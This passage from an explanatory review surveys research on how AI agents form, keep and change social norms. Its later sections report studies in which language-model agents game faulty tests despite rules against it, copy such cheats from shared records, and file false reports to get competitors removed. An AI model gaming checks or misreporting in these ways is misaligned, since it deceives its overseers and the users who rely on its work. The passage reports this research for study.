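Some groups settled on blue, although no agent preferred it. Even this was better than no agreement, because a plant's chance of ripening is proportional to the number of plants of its colour. An even mix of three colours therefore produces only a third as many berries as a field of one colour. The table gives the resulting rewards in relative units, assuming that agents share the ripe berries equally and spend no time planting.

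| Field | Agent that prefers red | Agent that prefers green |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 4 | 4 |
| All red | 18 | 9 |
| All green | 9 | 18 |
| All blue | 9 | 9 |

An all-blue field gives every agent more than twice the reward of an even mix. But replacing it with an all-red field would double the reward of half the agents and, once the change was complete, leave the others' rewards the same. Blue is the better choice only if equal rewards matter more than higher ones.

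A group can settle on planting blue by chance. If the agents happen to plant more blue early on and to punish free riders, their classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the agents then punish according to those labels. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It strengthens whatever pattern appears first, whether or not it is the best one.

Switching away from blue is hard even without punishment. A single red plant in a blue field ripens at 1/383 of the rate of the plants around it, too slowly for a double reward to make up the difference. Switching together also lowers rewards at first. Under the same growth rule, an agent that prefers red earns a third less when a third of the field is red than when it is all blue, and earns more only once over two-thirds is red. An agent that prefers green earns less throughout the change and returns to its original level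 only when the whole field is red. Punishment for planting the wrong colour makes switching even harder.

Later in training, groups with a clear leading colour changed little. Vinitsky and colleagues noticed a small drift in the mostly blue fields, perhaps because no agent preferred blue, but they report no group moving from blue to a better colour. They warn that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

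### When agents keep revising the standard

These norms stayed stable partly because the researchers froze the classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. The agents could still change their behaviour after that, but they could no longer update their model of what the group disapproved of.

When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers keep learning during the cleaning game instead of freezing them, the group's earnings rose sharply at first and then collapsed. They suggest two possible reasons for the collapse but don't settle on either. Agents sometimes punish cooperators by accident, and the classifier may learn from these accidents to label cooperation as misbehaviour. Alternatively, once nobody misbehaves, the classifier may get no more examples of misbehaviour and lose the ability to recognise it, so the misbehaviour returns.

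So agents that can revise their standard are not necessarily better at correcting it. Freezing the standard protected a useful norm in the cleaning game, but in the berry game it also kept groups that had settled on blue from changing theirs. The researchers did not repeat the unfrozen test with berries, so it is unknown whether a blue group would have switched to red or lost its norm altogether.

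Access to information mattered less. When each agent's classifier learned only from punishments that agent had seen, groups in the cleaning game earned less than those with the full public record but still more than those without classifiers.

Agents can also represent norms as explicit rules instead of patterns in a neural network. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents watch how others behave, estimate which rules are in force and comply with them while pursuing their own goals. They learned norms quickly from experienced agents and maintained them as the population changed. They also converged on shared norms when none existed at the start, but these agents had no earlier norm to abandon.

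## What happens when agents with different norms meet?

The agents in the berry and cleaning games learned together from the start, so no group arrived with a norm that another rejected. Leibo's team has since moved from training such agents to developing a general theory of appropriate behaviour among people and machines. The theory includes predictions about newcomers and how norms change.

### A theory without rewards

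The agents in the earlier experiments learned to do whatever earned the most reward. In their 2024 theory, Leibo and colleagues instead model a person as something like a language model, a program that continues a text with the words most likely to come next. The person, or "actor", remembers past events and continues the pattern, in effect asking what someone like them does in a situation like this. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives matter and that their ideas could be restated in terms of rewards, but they argue that leaving rewards out is simpler because the modeller doesn't have to guess how much each person values each outcome.

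A thought experiment about editing memories defines sensitivity to convention. Suppose an actor remembers people greeting one another with "hello", and someone rewrites those memories so that everyone said "duck duck duck". An actor that is sensitive to convention would now say "duck duck duck" too. If only some of the memories are rewritten, the actor is more likely to use the new greeting the larger that fraction is.

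Sanctions also work through memory. An actor is less likely to do something if it remembers that someone met with disapproval for it than if it remembers only the act. This is true even if the actor was not the target, or not present. Disapproval also spreads by precedent, because people condemn what they have heard others condemn. Once strangers across a society condemn the same act for this reason, they have a norm against it.

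Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations tend to keep their established norms, because each act of disapproval discourages the offence and gives everyone who hears of it another precedent for disapproving. They also conjecture that newcomers adopt the norms they find. This assumes that a newcomer recognises sanctions and thinks enough like the rest of the group. For example, the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit hosts in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to use stronger and stronger sanctions to make the point. Both conjectures rest on informal arguments rather than proofs.

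Newcomers may also learn norms without sanctions. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, an agent assumes that everyone follows the same rules, and infers a rule when others pass up an apparent gain, such as apples on someone else's land. These agents needed far less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error. But the assumption could mislead them where two groups differ. A rule counts as a norm only if the population as a whole nearly always follows it, so if half follow one rule and half follow the opposite, neither is a norm.

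### Why one actor cannot change a norm

An actor who behaves differently adds a few new precedents to many old ones. In their 2026 restatement of the theory, Leibo and colleagues add that one dissenter's example is too weak to change even the dissenter's own habits much, while everyone else keeps reminding them of the old pattern. A lone driver on the wrong side of the road can disrupt traffic but cannot get everyone else to switch sides. If a large enough fraction of drivers switched together, the new precedents would outweigh the old ones and the rest would follow. The theory does not specify how large that fraction must be.

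Laws can change faster than unspoken norms. People can learn a law from a sentence, and legal systems have procedures for changing laws, such as passing a bill in parliament. Unspoken norms, such as how close to stand to a stranger, have no such procedure. People absorb them through repeated exposure, and few could state them exactly. Similarly, a developer can add a written rule to a language model's instructions in minutes, but changing the model's habits takes further training.

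A law and an unspoken norm can also conflict, as on a road where the speed limit is 65 miles per hour and everyone drives at 75. Leibo and colleagues expect people to obey an unfamiliar law at first mainly when someone might enforce it. With enough repetition, they may obey it out of habit, even when alone.

The theory also describes how a group might abandon a bad norm. Many people may dislike a norm but keep quiet because they fear disapproval. When they notice that fewer people would disapprove, some drop the norm, which makes it safer for others to do the same, and the change can then be rapid. But sometimes the norm itself prevents this. For example, a norm that discourages talking about politics can hide how unpopular an authoritarian regime is. Leibo and colleagues give slavery as an example of an abhorrent practice that people once considered appropriate.

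Norms could also evolve among machines. Programs that learn norms from people will copy them imperfectly, and some versions will spread because they make communication more efficient. Machines might sanction one another by cutting off data, computing power or network access. Leibo and colleagues warn that if people could not sanction the machines, the machines' norms could drift away from human values. They think a society of only machines is unlikely on Earth, and expect people and machines to share institutions that grow out of existing ones.

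### Living with disagreement

Leibo and colleagues argue that people can disagree permanently about basic values and still live together, because they have ways to settle conflicts, including courts and legislatures. In their view, much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, instead assumes that a society shares some deep goal and that disagreements are misunderstandings. Any decision about a shared AI system will please some groups and disappoint others, so a society has to keep the losers engaged. But they argue that it depends above all on how well its ways of settling conflicts work.

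Leibo and colleagues write that when groups prefer different norms, the prevailing norm may shift with the balance of power and numbers, or through the process of resolving the conflict. This gives no reason to expect a fair result, since a group can win because it is larger.

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens without a court or legislature. They trained agents in pairs, then matched agents from different pairs. One game was a repeated version of the drivers' problem with unequal stakes. Some agents aimed for the highest total reward, and others also gave weight to equality. Each agent had a plan for cooperating by its own standard and a plan for punishing partners that defected.

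In games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In games with unequal stakes, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse if they did not. Agents trained with another method, which has no built-in standard of fairness, could also fail to coordinate with agents from other training runs, because each run could settle on a different agreement.

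A grid-world game showed how punishment can make things worse. Two agents must step on one kind of coin together to collect it, and one of them earns more from it than the other. An agent collects the second kind alone. The agents earn the most in total by taking only the shared coins, but an agent that cares about equality may expect the poorer partner to take a coin alone now and then. Agents that aimed for the highest total sometimes mistook this for cheating and punished it.

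Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to give each agent a list of acceptable standards. If the partner appears to be following another standard on the list, the agent picks again from the list instead of punishing. It still punishes behaviour that no standard on the list would justify. Cooperation improved in both games when at least one agent was flexible in this way. In the repeated drivers' game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists shared no standard.

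If both agents accept the same two standards and choose between them at random after each mismatch, they match half the time and waste only one round on average. If one agent accepts only equality, the wait is just as long, but the flexible agent always ends up giving way. In the drivers' game, the first driver's agent then gets 2 points a round instead of 4. Flexibility lets the agents agree instead of deadlocking, but it also gives each agent a reason not to compromise if the other is flexible. Stastny and colleagues found no way to avoid this trade-off. Their method also requires each agent to know the other's rewards, and people have to write the list of standards in advance.

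Leibo and colleagues could reply that two agents with fixed plans are not a society, since no third party saw the dispute and neither agent could learn from how others had settled similar ones. Stastny and colleagues could answer that a court helps only if both sides accept its authority, and that agents may also disagree about how to settle disagreements. The two conjectures don't resolve this. The first suggests that if two groups of similar size meet, each will keep its own norm, while the second gives no way to tell which group counts as the newcomers. The second also assumes that agents read each other's behaviour in the same way, which fails in the coin game because agents mistake fairness for cheating.

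### Conventions and committed minorities among language models

Agents built on language models are closer to the actors in the theory, because they have already learned a culture from human text and act on what is in their memory. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested whether such agents would form a convention without anyone organising it. They repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and asked each agent to choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent could see only its last five interactions and had no information that it belonged to a larger group.

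Groups of agents built on each of four models agreed on a single letter. Groups using three of the models took about 15 rounds, and those using the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. These results support the claim that precedent alone can create a convention, but this was an easy case because every letter was equally good and no agent started out committed to one.

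Groups settled on some letters more often than others, partly because individual agents of some models favoured certain letters from the start. But groups built on Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had favourites, although single agents of those models showed no significant preference before their first interaction. The bias arose as the agents responded to one another's choices, so a developer who tested only one agent would have missed it.

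Ashery and colleagues then added a minority of agents that gave a different letter whatever their partners did. Such minorities could overturn the established convention, which fits the theory that a large enough minority can change what the rest do. How large it must be seems to depend on the setting. Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical estimates of 10 to 40 per cent of the population, and observations of linguistic and social change in which as few as 0.3 per cent were enough. The minority won by not adapting, much as the inflexible agents did in Stastny and colleagues' games.

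### Cheating that spreads even when rejected

A group's practice can also conflict with a written rule. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one incorrect test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem. The study covered 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

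When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

Rejecting a cheat from the outset did not stop it from spreading either. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. This is compatible with Leibo and colleagues' definition of a sanction, under which disapproval makes an act less likely than it would be without the disapproval. A rejected cheat is still a precedent, so seeing one may make an agent more likely to cheat than seeing an empty record would.

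Vaid also considers another explanation, that some agents may have copied a useful method rather than followed a norm, because the record showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. The label must have mattered as well, because the same cheat spread much more when the record labeled it as accepted.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and no work was marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over four rounds. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so the planted cheater was not the only source of cheating. Still, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

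This result may still be consistent with the theory's claim that one actor can't change a norm, because the agents had not built up a norm of honesty among themselves. The experimenter had given them a rule, and they had few precedents for following it, so a single bad example had few good ones to outweigh.

Honest agents could slow the spread by warning the others. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12 per cent instead of 30. In a smaller team where the cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. But if the record already listed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning. Vaid also cites a 2026 case study, co-written by Leibo, in which agents reported a cheat to the rest of their group but had no way to stop it.

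The habit depended partly on memory. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 per cent compared with 32 per cent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. The habit also varied by model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

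### Enforcement that agents can abuse

If warnings are not enough, a designer can let agents report offenders and remove them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. All the agents received the same written norms, but half were bad actors. Some had been trained on unrelated harmful material, such as insecure computer code, and others were told to win at all costs. The simplest system immediately removed any agent that was reported.

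The bad actors trained on harmful material broke the norms and also filed false reports to get rid of competitors, which nobody had trained or told them to do. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the bad actors trained this way filed mostly accurate reports. Overfishing reduced everyone's catch, so even a selfish agent gained by reporting the real offenders. Bad actors instructed to win at all costs filed many more false reports there.

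Ye and Steinhardt's better systems keep a reliability score for each agent and penalize repeated false reports more and more heavily. The best one wrongly removed good agents half as often as the simplest system and caught the same share of bad ones. However, no design was best in every setting.

Every agent in these systems had the same norms, and a separate language model judged who had broken them, so the systems address bad faith but not disagreement about norms. If two groups sincerely followed different standards of fairness, each group's honest reports would look false by the other's standard, and a reliability score based on one standard would penalise the group that followed the other.
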